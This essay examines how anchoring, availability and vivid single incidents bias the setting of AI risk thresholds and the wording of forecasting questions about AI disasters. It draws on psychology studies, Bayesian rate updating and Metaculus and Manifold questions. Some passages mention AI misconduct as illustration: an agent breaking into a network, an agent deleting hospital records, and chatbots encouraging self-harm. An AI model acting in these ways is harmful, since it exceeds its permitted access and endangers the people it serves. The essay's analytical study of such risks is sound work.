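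Anchoring has replicated much better for factual estimates. In 2014 the Many Labs project, an international group of psychologists, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with about 5,000 people. Participants who read that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed 1.03 million on average, while those who read that it had fewer than 5 million guessed 3 million, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.41. However, both statements were true, so participants may have taken them as hints.

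### Three explanations of anchoring

Psychologists disagree about why people anchor. The three main explanations make different predictions about the ferry committee, which had 60 in mind and chose 40.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it in steps and stop at the first number that seems plausible. Suppose a committee's members find any number from 10 to 40 plausible. They would stop at 40 if they started from 60, and at 10 if they started from 1. On this view, members with a precise idea of the right number should anchor less, and members in a hurry should anchor more.

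Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of insufficient adjustment into a formula in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person changes their estimate in jumps of a fixed size, with a pause before each jump, up to some maximum number of jumps. If the committee members start at 60 deaths and lower their number by 5 every minute, they reach 50 after two minutes and 40 after four, so a chairman who stops them early gets a higher threshold.

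Four preregistered studies with 898 people found no such effect of time. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure either double or half the true length. The high anchors raised estimates by 1,567 km on average, but a time limit made no reliable difference. The test was slightly weak because people with the limit didn't report feeling more rushed, although they answered in about half the time. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, but they still expect some form of adjustment to be the best explanation.

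Experiments on mental load also give inconsistent results. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that load strengthened anchoring and concluded that its results best fit adjustment and "noise" accounts. Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 people in total, in which load made no difference. A tired or hurried committee might therefore anchor more, but a long meeting can't be relied on to prevent anchoring.

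A second explanation, selective accessibility, is that people test whether the anchor could be right and so recall facts that fit it. Asked whether the threshold should be 60, the members think of large ferries and crowded holiday sailings, and those facts then influence the number they choose. If this is correct, the anchor changes what they believe about ferries, so we would expect them to also overestimate how many people will die in the next sinking, and perhaps to demand more lifeboats.

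Röseler and colleagues consider this model falsified, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). But Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, arguing from people's eye movements during estimation tasks that both processes occur.

According to the third explanation, scale distortion, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem. The members' view of the danger stays the same, but 40 looks small beside 60, so they use a higher number to express the same opinion. The effect should disappear once they have considered other death counts, and it shouldn't affect a threshold they write in words.

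Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested whether considering other numbers after an anchor removes its effect. A device like a slot machine gave 512 people a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower. People compared every object with its number before estimating any of the sizes in metres, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Scale distortion can't easily explain the results, because estimates were still about 234 metres higher for an anchor of 1,000 than for an anchor of 1, while the number people had considered just before had little influence.

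Bahník also describes earlier work in which anchors still affected factual estimates a week later and the prices people put on goods eight weeks later. So if a committee has debated a threshold of 60, discussing other items or waiting a week before deciding may not undo the effect.

### Estate agents, doctors, judges and scientists

In the classic study of professional anchoring, Northcraft and Neale (1987) showed estate agents a house, gave different agents different asking prices, and found that their valuations followed the asking price. No large preregistered replication with estate agents seems to exist. *Accuracy of Households' Dwelling Valuations, Housing Demand and Mortgage Decisions* describes anchoring as widespread among professional valuers, and cites Gallimore's finding that valuers tend to form an early judgment and then look for evidence to support it.

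These results are hard to interpret because an asking price can be informative. A seller may know about a new roof, and a past sale shows what somebody was willing to pay. An agent who ignored the asking price and past sales would value homes less accurately.

Doctors have anchored on much less informative numbers. For *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues mailed Iowa physicians a description of a woman who might have a blood clot in the lung, and 191 replied. Half first answered whether the chance of a clot was more or less than 1%, and half whether it was more or less than 90%. Their average estimates were 23% and 53%, an anchoring index of about 0.34. Telling some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers didn't reduce the effect.

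However, the doctors' choice of treatment was the same with either anchor. An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result with HIV-positive patients. Their estimates of the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke were 43% with the low anchor and 64% with the high one, but the anchors had no overall effect on what the patients recommended doing.

Anchors may still affect decisions. Brewer and colleagues scored the doctors' choices on only three levels (wait, test or treat), and 112 of the 174 doctors they scored were on the middle one, so a small shift would have been hard to see. But Röseler and colleagues also found that anchoring disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. Anchors may influence the numbers people write down more than what they decide to do. If so, a committee that must write down a number of deaths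 is more exposed to anchoring than one that reads descriptions of ten accidents and picks which ones operators should have to report.

Criminal sentencing is the closest parallel to threshold-setting, because a judge has to turn an opinion about seriousness into a number with no correct value. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges considered a demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. The higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer, an anchoring index of about 0.36. A computer science student playing the prosecutor made the demand, and the judges knew it came from a non-expert.

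Mussweiler and Strack also developed the selective accessibility model, so support from other teams is especially valuable. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments in which legal decisions were influenced by a cap on damages, an award on a television court show, or a figure in a meritless objection. It also cites several observational studies that point to anchoring in real rulings. These studies make it unlikely that the effect depends on one laboratory's materials, although they are not exact replications.

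Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants. The anchoring effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that included a group without an anchor, and 0.91 in studies that did not. They found some evidence of publication bias. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance change the size of the effect, but not enough to show that experience as a judge protects against anchoring.

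Bystranowski and colleagues discuss a theory that may explain why experts might agree about a danger and still anchor on different numbers. Kahneman and colleagues proposed in 1998 that jurors first feel outrage, then decide how severely to punish, and finally convert that severity into dollars. Jurors agree fairly well on the outrage and the severity, but the dollar scale has no upper limit and nothing to mark what counts as "severe", so the awards vary widely and follow whatever anchors are present. The number of deaths is a similar scale, so five AI experts could all call an accident catastrophic and still have no shared reason to set the threshold at 50 deaths rather than 5,000.

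In by far the largest of these studies of professionals, *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) asked 12,041 researchers to rate, from 1 to 100, a paper they had once cited. Some first said whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than a randomly chosen access code for the questionnaire. A code 10 points higher raised the rating by 1 point, or by 0.7 points if the researchers had been warned that the code might act as an anchor. That is an index of 0.07 to 0.10, far below the doctors' 0.34.

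Researchers who knew the paper well were no less affected. In the group that had received the warning, people whose work was closest to the paper anchored slightly more. In an earlier study by the same team, researchers only typed in the code and showed no anchoring, which suggests that the comparison matters. Only 2.84% of invited researchers took part, but the preregistered plan and the large number of responses make this better evidence than most of how much an irrelevant number affects a specialist's judgment.

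Professionals may be somewhat less susceptible to anchoring than other people, but the difference is uncertain. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, found a strong overall correlation (about 0.5) between anchors and outcomes. The correlation was weaker among professional negotiators and when other numbers were available, though neither difference was statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that experts are not immune, but a plainly irrelevant number may have quite a small effect.

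### When the anchor is also evidence

These experiments are hard to apply to AI mainly because most of their anchors carry little or no information, whereas a recent accident usually carries some. A committee that moves its threshold after an accident may be learning from it, so a high anchoring index would not show whether the change reflected learning or bias.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested an AI model for anchoring. On general-knowledge questions whose answers the model knew, its median anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. The paper gives about 0.49 as the human figure. Repeating the anchor was arguably rational, even though it looks like extreme bias, because the model had no other information to use.

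A rational person who already has an estimate should move it only part of the way toward a new case. That fraction, the weight of the case, is the variance of the person's estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the case. (Variance is the square of the typical error.) Suppose a newcomer and an expert are estimating how many people a serious AI accident would typically kill, and the toll of a single accident differs from the typical figure by about 90 deaths. The newcomer's estimate is also uncertain by 90, so the weight should be 8,100 ÷ 16,200, or 0.5. The expert's estimate is uncertain by only 30, so the weight should be 900 ÷ 9,000, or 0.1.

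If an expert and a newcomer both show an index of 0.4, the expert has moved too far and the newcomer not quite far enough. This also weakens the earlier evidence about knowledge. Well-informed people would anchor less if knowledge protected them from bias, but they would also anchor less if everyone were simply learning, because they have less to learn from a new case.

Evidence about AI advice has the same ambiguity. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed images, saw an AI's assessments and then revised their own. They gave the AI's advice a weight of about 0.5, and more under time pressure. They moved toward it whether or not doing so would improve their answer. But if two independent estimates are equally accurate, the best policy is to average them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Even if the experts had weighed the advice perfectly, they would sometimes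 have moved toward bad advice.

Researchers studying court awards have partly separated learning from anchoring by asking people about their beliefs as well as for numbers. The amount a plaintiff demands could be a sign of how badly they were hurt. If people were learning from the demand, a larger one should also change how severe they think the harm was. In work by Chapman and Bornstein that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, larger demands led to larger awards without changing how severe people thought the harm was.

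One trial tested whether experts abandon an anchor once they have decisive evidence against it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated graph frozen on a frame that made the results look poor. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working graph and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the working graph from the start.

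The revised scores were indistinguishable from those of the second group, so the reviewers showed no sign of anchoring on their first opinion. This gives some support to the learning account, but the frozen graph had lowered the overall scores only modestly, so any anchoring would have been hard to detect. The new evidence was also unusually clear. For an AI company, the equivalent would be learning that an accident killed 6 people instead of 60, not reading another ambiguous incident report.

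Laboratory experiments with irrelevant anchors are a fair model for how people set thresholds for tolerable deaths, because no accident can show how many deaths are tolerable. They are a poorer model for capability thresholds, where a recent case can be real evidence.

### An experiment on threshold setters

A better experiment would use people who write thresholds, such as staff who draft safety frameworks, legislative aides and writers of forecasting questions. Everyone would read the same table of 30 AI accidents, with the date, cause and death toll of each. Two of the accidents, equally recent and described in equally dry language, would have death tolls of 20 and 500. A coin toss would decide which of the two each participant discussed first, and participants would know the choice was random. They would then say whether the death toll that triggers an operator's duty to report should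 be higher or lower than the first accident's, and finally set that threshold themselves.

Because all participants would have the same evidence, learning could not explain a difference between the groups. Suppose the median threshold was 60 deaths among people who discussed the smaller accident and 120 among those who discussed the larger one. The logarithmic index would be ln(120 ÷ 60) ÷ ln(500 ÷ 20), or about 0.22, and all of it would be distortion.

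Other groups would see 20 or 500 presented as the output of a random number generator. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* makes a similar comparison in AI models, describing the same number as either random or from a reliable source. It subtracts the index for one condition from the index for the other and calls the difference "source selectivity". If threshold setters had a similar index for random numbers and real death tolls, that would suggest the number itself caused the effect. An effect only for real accidents would suggest that people were giving one case special treatment even though the table already included it.

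Participants would also estimate how many accidents will happen in the next five years and how many deaths those accidents will cause. If the anchor changed these estimates as well as the threshold, that would favour selective accessibility. If it changed only the threshold, scale distortion would be more plausible, and a committee might avoid the problem by describing the threshold in words.

Measuring learning would require another pair of groups, one reading the table with the 500-death accident and the other reading a table without it. Before the experiment, statisticians would calculate how much the accident should change an estimate of future deaths. If the two groups' estimates differed by about that much, the result would support the learning account. A larger difference would directly measure distortion.

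To test the bargaining account, the researchers could ask some participants to represent an operator whose worst accident had killed 45 people. If most of them proposed a threshold just above 45 regardless of which accident they had discussed, the operator's interests would have influenced them more than the anchor did.

The greatest practical obstacle is finding enough participants. Researchers need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, and about 175 for a gap of 0.3. Few people have written an AI threshold, so researchers would probably have to ask each participant to set several or recruit from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. The experiment could show how groups behave, but not which individuals to trust with a threshold. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of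 Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that most tasks measure a person's susceptibility very poorly. A company therefore could not use such a test to pick a committee that doesn't anchor.

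## Does one vivid case count for more than it should?

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how far one more rare, random event should move an estimate. The change can be large or almost zero, depending on what people knew beforehand.

### How far one event should move an estimate

Suppose serious AI accidents happen independently, at an unknown average rate per year. The number of accidents in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, and a Gamma distribution conveniently describes someone's uncertainty about the rate. Its two parameters work like an imaginary record of *a* accidents in *b* years, and the best estimate of the rate is *a* ÷ *b*. If *k* more accidents happen over the next *t* years, the estimate becomes (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *t*).

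Two regulators who both expect 0.10 accidents a year can respond differently to the same accident without either being biased. In this example, the first knows little, and her estimate carries as much weight as a record of 1 accident in 10 years. The second has studied similar machines in older industries, and his carries as much weight as a record of 10 accidents in 100 years. If one accident happens the following year, her estimate should rise to 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18, an increase of 82%. His should rise to 11 ÷ 101, or 0.109, an increase of 9%. If the law required extra safeguards whenever the expected rate passed 0.15, only she would have to demand them.

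Like the newcomer in the earlier example, she was less certain than he was. Before the accident, her 95% range for the rate was about 0.003 to 0.37 a year, while his was 0.05 to 0.17.

The second regulator might doubt that his long record still applies. If AI has changed so much that ten old years count as only one new one, his 10 accidents in 100 years count as 1 in 10, and an 82% increase is right for him too. This is probably the best defence of a strong reaction to a recent accident, but it also commits him to lowering his estimate quickly when no accidents happen. Had the accident not happened, five quiet years should have lowered an estimate based on 1 accident in 10 years from 0.10 to 0.067, and one based on 10 in 100 only to 0.095. A regulator is being inconsistent if he discounts the old record after an accident but gives it full weight after quiet years.

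The formula doesn't include how vivid the accident was. The accident counts once, whether two engineers read about it or ten million people watched the video. Suppose the video makes the first regulator react as though three accidents had happened. Her estimate becomes 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36, when the evidence supports 0.18. People in an availability cascade make much the same mistake when they count each retelling of a story as new evidence.

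### Judging frequency by memory

Few people do this calculation. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often rely instead on availability, which is how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. On others the men were the famous ones. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down all the names they could remember, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

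The experiment is clear evidence of distortion, because fame has no bearing on how many names are on a list. It is weaker evidence of how large the distortion is, since even a tiny error is enough to produce the wrong answer when comparing 19 names with 20. In another of the experiments, people heard pairs of character traits one to four times each, then estimated how often each pair had come up. They gave higher estimates for pairs that seem to belong together, such as "alert" and "witty", than for unrelated pairs. But Tversky and Kahneman call this bias slight and say the estimates were generally accurate.

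They also mention that an accident seems more likely for a while after one sees a car overturned by the road. They are appealing to the reader's experience, not reporting a result, and they describe the effect as temporary. But if a committee chooses a threshold before the fear has passed, the consequences can last.

In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found much larger errors in people's beliefs about real dangers. As Read the Sequences' *Availability* recounts, people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. They probably made these errors because people hear more about accidents and murders. But such beliefs build up over years of news, so the study can't show how much effect a single case has.

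### Stories against statistics

According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a story about one woman on welfare. They told some participants that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told the rest nothing about how typical she was. The story changed participants' attitudes to welfare recipients in general, even when they knew she was atypical.

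If people read AI incidents in the same way, a warning that an incident was unusual may do little good. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network during a test for which engineers had switched off its safeguards. The incident shows something about the agent's abilities but very little about how often such break-ins happen in ordinary use. A legislator might read that the safeguards were off and still think that break-ins are common. However, Hamill and colleagues measured attitudes to a group of people, and attitudes can change while numerical estimates stay the same.

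Vividness may not explain such results. When Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982, they found little support for the idea that vivid information generally has more influence, as psychologists had once expected. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people process vivid information, still describes it as carrying disproportionate weight. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that vividness often has no effect on attitudes and can either strengthen or weaken a message. They suggest that vivid details bring more associations to mind, and that the judgment then depends on whether those associations are favourable. A dramatic account of an AI agent deleting a hospital's records might remind one official of other computer disasters, and another of how quickly the hospital restored its backups.

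The evidence is stronger when researchers compare a story with statistics. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the subject was health, or they were affected themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when people were less engaged.

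AI thresholds don't fall clearly into either category. An engineered pandemic is a severe threat to health, so a story might well outweigh statistics when a committee discusses biological weapons. A threshold for financial losses is less likely to provoke strong emotion, especially in officials whose own money is safe. If the finding applies to AI thresholds, we would expect recent cases to distort biological thresholds more than financial ones.

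Stories may also last longer in memory. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that they come to mind more easily than statistics. A committee that hears about one accident and sees a table of 300 might weigh them sensibly that day, but if it doesn't choose a threshold until a month later, its members may remember the accident and have forgotten the table. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that stories significantly increased people's sense of risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances.

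Later studies have given little support to one famous result in this area. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people give more to a single identified victim than to victims described by statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. It estimated an effect of zero, with an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found only a weak effect across 22 experiments. The effect may still exist in some settings. *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (2024) found it when meat-eaters donated real money to save a runaway calf from slaughter, though only for a single identified animal. Even a reliable effect on donations would be weak evidence about thresholds, because someone can give generously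 to one victim without thinking that there are many more.

### What people conclude from one AI's failure

People may generalise more readily from one AI to others than from one person to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by one AI changes what people think of AIs as a group. The paper also cites earlier research in which an AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a human's failure affected opinions of other humans.

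Giving one case a lot of weight could be quite reasonable. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so a failure in one copy is direct evidence about all the others. A failure by one human employee is less informative about their colleagues. But a failure in one company's model is weaker evidence about a competitor's model, so a regulator would need some reason to think other developers' models share the flaw before tightening the rules for all of them.

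The ideal evidence would be people's risk estimates before and after a real AI incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) instead reports estimates from before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less (correlation −0.38). The two regulators differed in the same way, so the pattern is what we would expect if the audience was learning.

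People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, which the paper takes as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But a frightening story could also make people both more worried and more certain. A talk also offers arguments, while an incident may offer only an example. And people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical of the public or of the officials who set thresholds.

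For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants each read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary AI tool. About half read only how somebody used the tool. The rest also read how it failed, then judged how likely something similar was in the real world. Because only the second group answered that question, the survey can't show whether reading about the failure raised their estimates. Asking both groups would have made it possible to measure that effect.

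### Neglect of rare events

People can also give rare events too little weight, especially when they learn about a risk from experience instead of reading the odds. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. In a typical experiment, people choose between losing $3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing $32. One group reads those odds. The other group is told nothing about the options and draws as many sample results as they like from two boxes before choosing. In an early study, 36% of the people who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who drew samples. Accepting the certain $3 loss is a little like paying for a safeguard, and experience made people less willing to do it.

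Across the experiments, the gap between the two groups averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky. The gap arose mainly because people stopped sampling too soon. When one option was safe, they typically made 14 draws. If seven of those came from the risky box, the chance of never seeing a loss that had a 10% chance on each draw was 0.9^7, or about 48%. Some of the gap remained even when people's samples matched the true odds.

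AI catastrophes are presumably much rarer than one in ten. If one has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 90% of committees with ten years' experience will never have seen one, and those that rely on experience may treat the danger as close to zero. A vivid case could then bring their estimates closer to the truth. But a committee that did see a catastrophe in those ten years would have a record of one in ten, which is ten times the true rate, and the vivid case would push its members' estimates further from the truth. Whether a vivid case improves people's estimates therefore depends on what they believed before it.

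A single vivid case can make people overestimate the chance of a similar event and underestimate how bad the next one could be. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that people managing flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about. Similarly, after a ferry sinking that kills 60 people, a committee might overestimate the chance of another sinking but fail to plan for one that kills 300.

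When people stop gathering evidence also matters. Wulff and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to their latest draws only when they could decide when to stop. One explanation is that they tend to stop just after a result that impresses them. Regulators often have the same freedom, and an accident can easily prompt them to stop studying a problem and write a rule.

Suppose many regulators each oversee an industry with a 10% chance of an accident every year. Each waits for the first accident, then estimates the yearly rate by dividing one by the number of years so far. Some will wait thirty years, but others will see an accident in the first year and conclude that accidents happen every year. Their estimates will average about 0.26 accidents a year, more than twice the true rate. If they had started with a belief weighted as if they had already seen 1 accident in 10 years, and used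 the earlier formula, the average would be about 0.12. So a regulator who acts straight after an accident can avoid most of this error by giving proper weight to what was known before.

### Incident counts without denominators

Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who recalls that nearly all his suicidal patients were severely depressed and concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. Only a minority of depressed patients do, but those who don't are harder to remember. Learning about AI risk from an incident database presents a similar problem, because the database includes failures but leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

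The number of incidents in a database is roughly the number of times people used AI, multiplied by the chance of harm per use and the share of harms that somebody reported. If use triples and the share reported doubles, the count rises sixfold even if the chance of harm per use stays the same. To calculate a base rate, an analyst needs the number of uses and the reporting rate, and public databases contain neither.

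In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) projected the number of reported AI incidents and hazards to 2030. They used a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its monthly count rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024, and in their worst case it passes 2,500 by 2030. This may be a useful forecast of how many reports officials will have to read, which was the paper's main concern, but it doesn't forecast how dangerous AI will be.

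Self-driving cars are a rare case where an incident database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. The database never showed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint that the cars were getting safer.

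Counts can also rise late when a danger is growing. Reports of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues found that the increase had begun in March 2022. They estimated availability from the number of users who had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing website, which is a crude measure of use. But if they are right, a regulator watching the raw count would have reacted about a year late.

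Severity is uncertain as well. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified 499 reported incidents and assumed the worst when they couldn't tell whether anyone had been harmed. For example, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as a mistake that caused significant harm. This was reasonable for mapping the kinds of harm AI can cause, and they warn that their data probably don't represent how often those harms happen. Someone who used the same data to set a threshold would count some harms that may never have occurred. They would also miss harms that build up gradually, because the databases list single events.

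*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a denominator can change the interpretation of incident counts. It examines how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where Americans sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. Half of the 12 described individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general reports.

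Using company figures and surveys, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%, so chatbots had apparently become safer per conversation while doing more harm in total. The estimates are rough and mostly extend figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that the danger was escalating. In the remaining cases they couldn't determine the trend.

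The average could also hide a problem in a smaller group. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, and some chatbots that play fictional characters are especially popular with them. If those chatbots did not improve, the memorable cases would be a better guide to the danger for teenagers than the average.

The amount of use also matters for the two regulators, because the earlier formula measured experience in years. Suppose that people use AI as much in the year of the accident as in the previous ten years combined. The first regulator's record then goes from 1 accident in 10 units of use to 2 in 20, and her estimate of the danger per use doesn't change. If she sets a capability threshold based on that danger, she has no reason to move it after the accident. But if use stays at the new level, she should expect about one accident a year instead of one every ten years, and the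 total harm may well exceed a risk threshold that it used to be well below.

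## How the number in a forecasting question affects the forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that AI "might cause a disaster" until the question writer defines a disaster, sets a deadline, says who will judge the outcome, and chooses a threshold such as 100 deaths. The judge must be able to check afterwards whether the threshold was reached. The threshold should also leave the answer uncertain, because a question with an obvious answer reveals little about forecasters' skill.

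A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten says every good forecaster would answer no if asked whether a particular proton will decay this year. The reader estimates that a contest with *n* questions can't test people's accuracy on probabilities below roughly 5/*n*. With 100 questions the limit is roughly 5%, so such a contest would show almost nothing about who is good at forecasting an AI disaster with a 0.1% chance.

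A number not far above the latest record usually meets both requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). One question in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Asking about one-hour tasks would have been pointless because AI had already passed that mark, and the Institute would have learned little for years by asking about thousand-hour tasks.

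A question writer can ask about several thresholds instead of one. *Long list of AI questions*, for example, asks when a model will first reach 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the maximum score on a reasoning test. Most questions about AI disasters still use a single threshold.

### Three questions about deaths and damage

The Metaculus question about 100 deaths or $1 billion began as a draft on the forum LessWrong in August 2021. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* asked what early AI disasters might make the public take the risks seriously, and requested help wording a question that people could resolve sensibly. The draft already included both figures but didn't explain them.

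A commenter then brought up MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that people blamed for more than 100 deaths, and asked how much AI a similar system would need for such a tragedy to count. The commenter also wanted to distinguish unexpected AI failures from cases where people misused an AI that worked reasonably well. The draft had asked about an event "precipitated by AI". The published version requires an "AI malfunction" and, according to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, excludes disasters that humans ordered or caused through negligence.

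The Boeing crashes may have influenced which disasters count, but the figure of 100 probably didn't come from them. It was chosen before anyone mentioned the crashes, and the author replied as though the example were new. This would be selection, in which a recent case affects what people measure, rather than anchoring.

The second question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, uses the same two figures but covers different events. It is on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money. Its author excludes ordinary stock-market swings, giving the 2010 flash crash as an example, and requires a single incident. A crash by an AI-piloted aircraft would count, and so would a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves.

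In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. A commenter on the Manifold question suggested that this might already count as the disaster if ChatGPT had written the bug. The question's author was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. In February 2025 the author added that an event would count if a human told an AI to cause a disaster and left the planning to it. Such an event would not count on Metaculus, so the two sites' probabilities aren't directly comparable even though the numbers in their questions match.

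In December 2025, a clarification to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Manifold question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* allowed deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars to accumulate over time, even if the cars were safer than human drivers, as long as people blamed the AI. A fleet that drove 100 billion miles a year and killed one person every 200 million miles would reach 1,000 deaths in two years, even if human drivers would have killed twice as many people over the same distance. The threshold stayed the same, but the forecast could now depend on how widely self-driving cars are used rather than on the risk of a catastrophe.

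A memorable event can also suggest a question's theme without setting its threshold. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of …* would resolve only if AI killed at least a billion people, so a commenter proposed a "more resolvable" alternative, a "9/11-style acute disaster" with at least 100 deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. The commenter seems to have taken the type of disaster from the attacks but chosen a much lower death toll so that the question might resolve in time to be useful.

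Writers who combine deaths with damage also have to decide how much damage is as serious as one death, and their answers differ widely. The question about 100 deaths or $1 billion sets one death equal to $10 million. LEAP has asked about 50 deaths or $100 billion, which is $2 billion per death. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which is $100,000 per death. The last two rates differ by a factor of 20,000. It seems unlikely that either pair of figures came from careful thought about how deaths compare with money.

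### Does the probability fall when the number rises?

If forecasters pay attention to the number of deaths in a question, they should give a lower probability when that number is higher. How much lower depends on how disaster sizes are distributed. Under a power law with exponent α, the expected number of disasters that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α. With an exponent of 1, doubling *x* halves the expected number. Someone who gives a 2% chance to a disaster that kills at least 50 people should then give about 1% for at least 100 and about 0.1% for at least 1,000.

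High probabilities fall less steeply as the threshold rises, because several disasters may happen and only one is needed to resolve the question. If disasters are independent and λ is the expected number of them, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If we treat this as a question about deaths alone, λ is about 0.97. It should be half as large for 100 deaths, giving a 38% chance, and a twentieth as large for 1,000 deaths, giving 5%. If experts also said about 60% for both of these thresholds, they would be responding to the story of an AI disaster and ignoring the number.

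The Institute asked about only one of these, but a Manifold user called Scrooge McDuck has asked the same question at eight levels. One example is *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* The table compares the April 2025 prices with what a power law would give, starting from the market price of 78% for 100 deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Market | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.19 |
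|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 14% | 62% |
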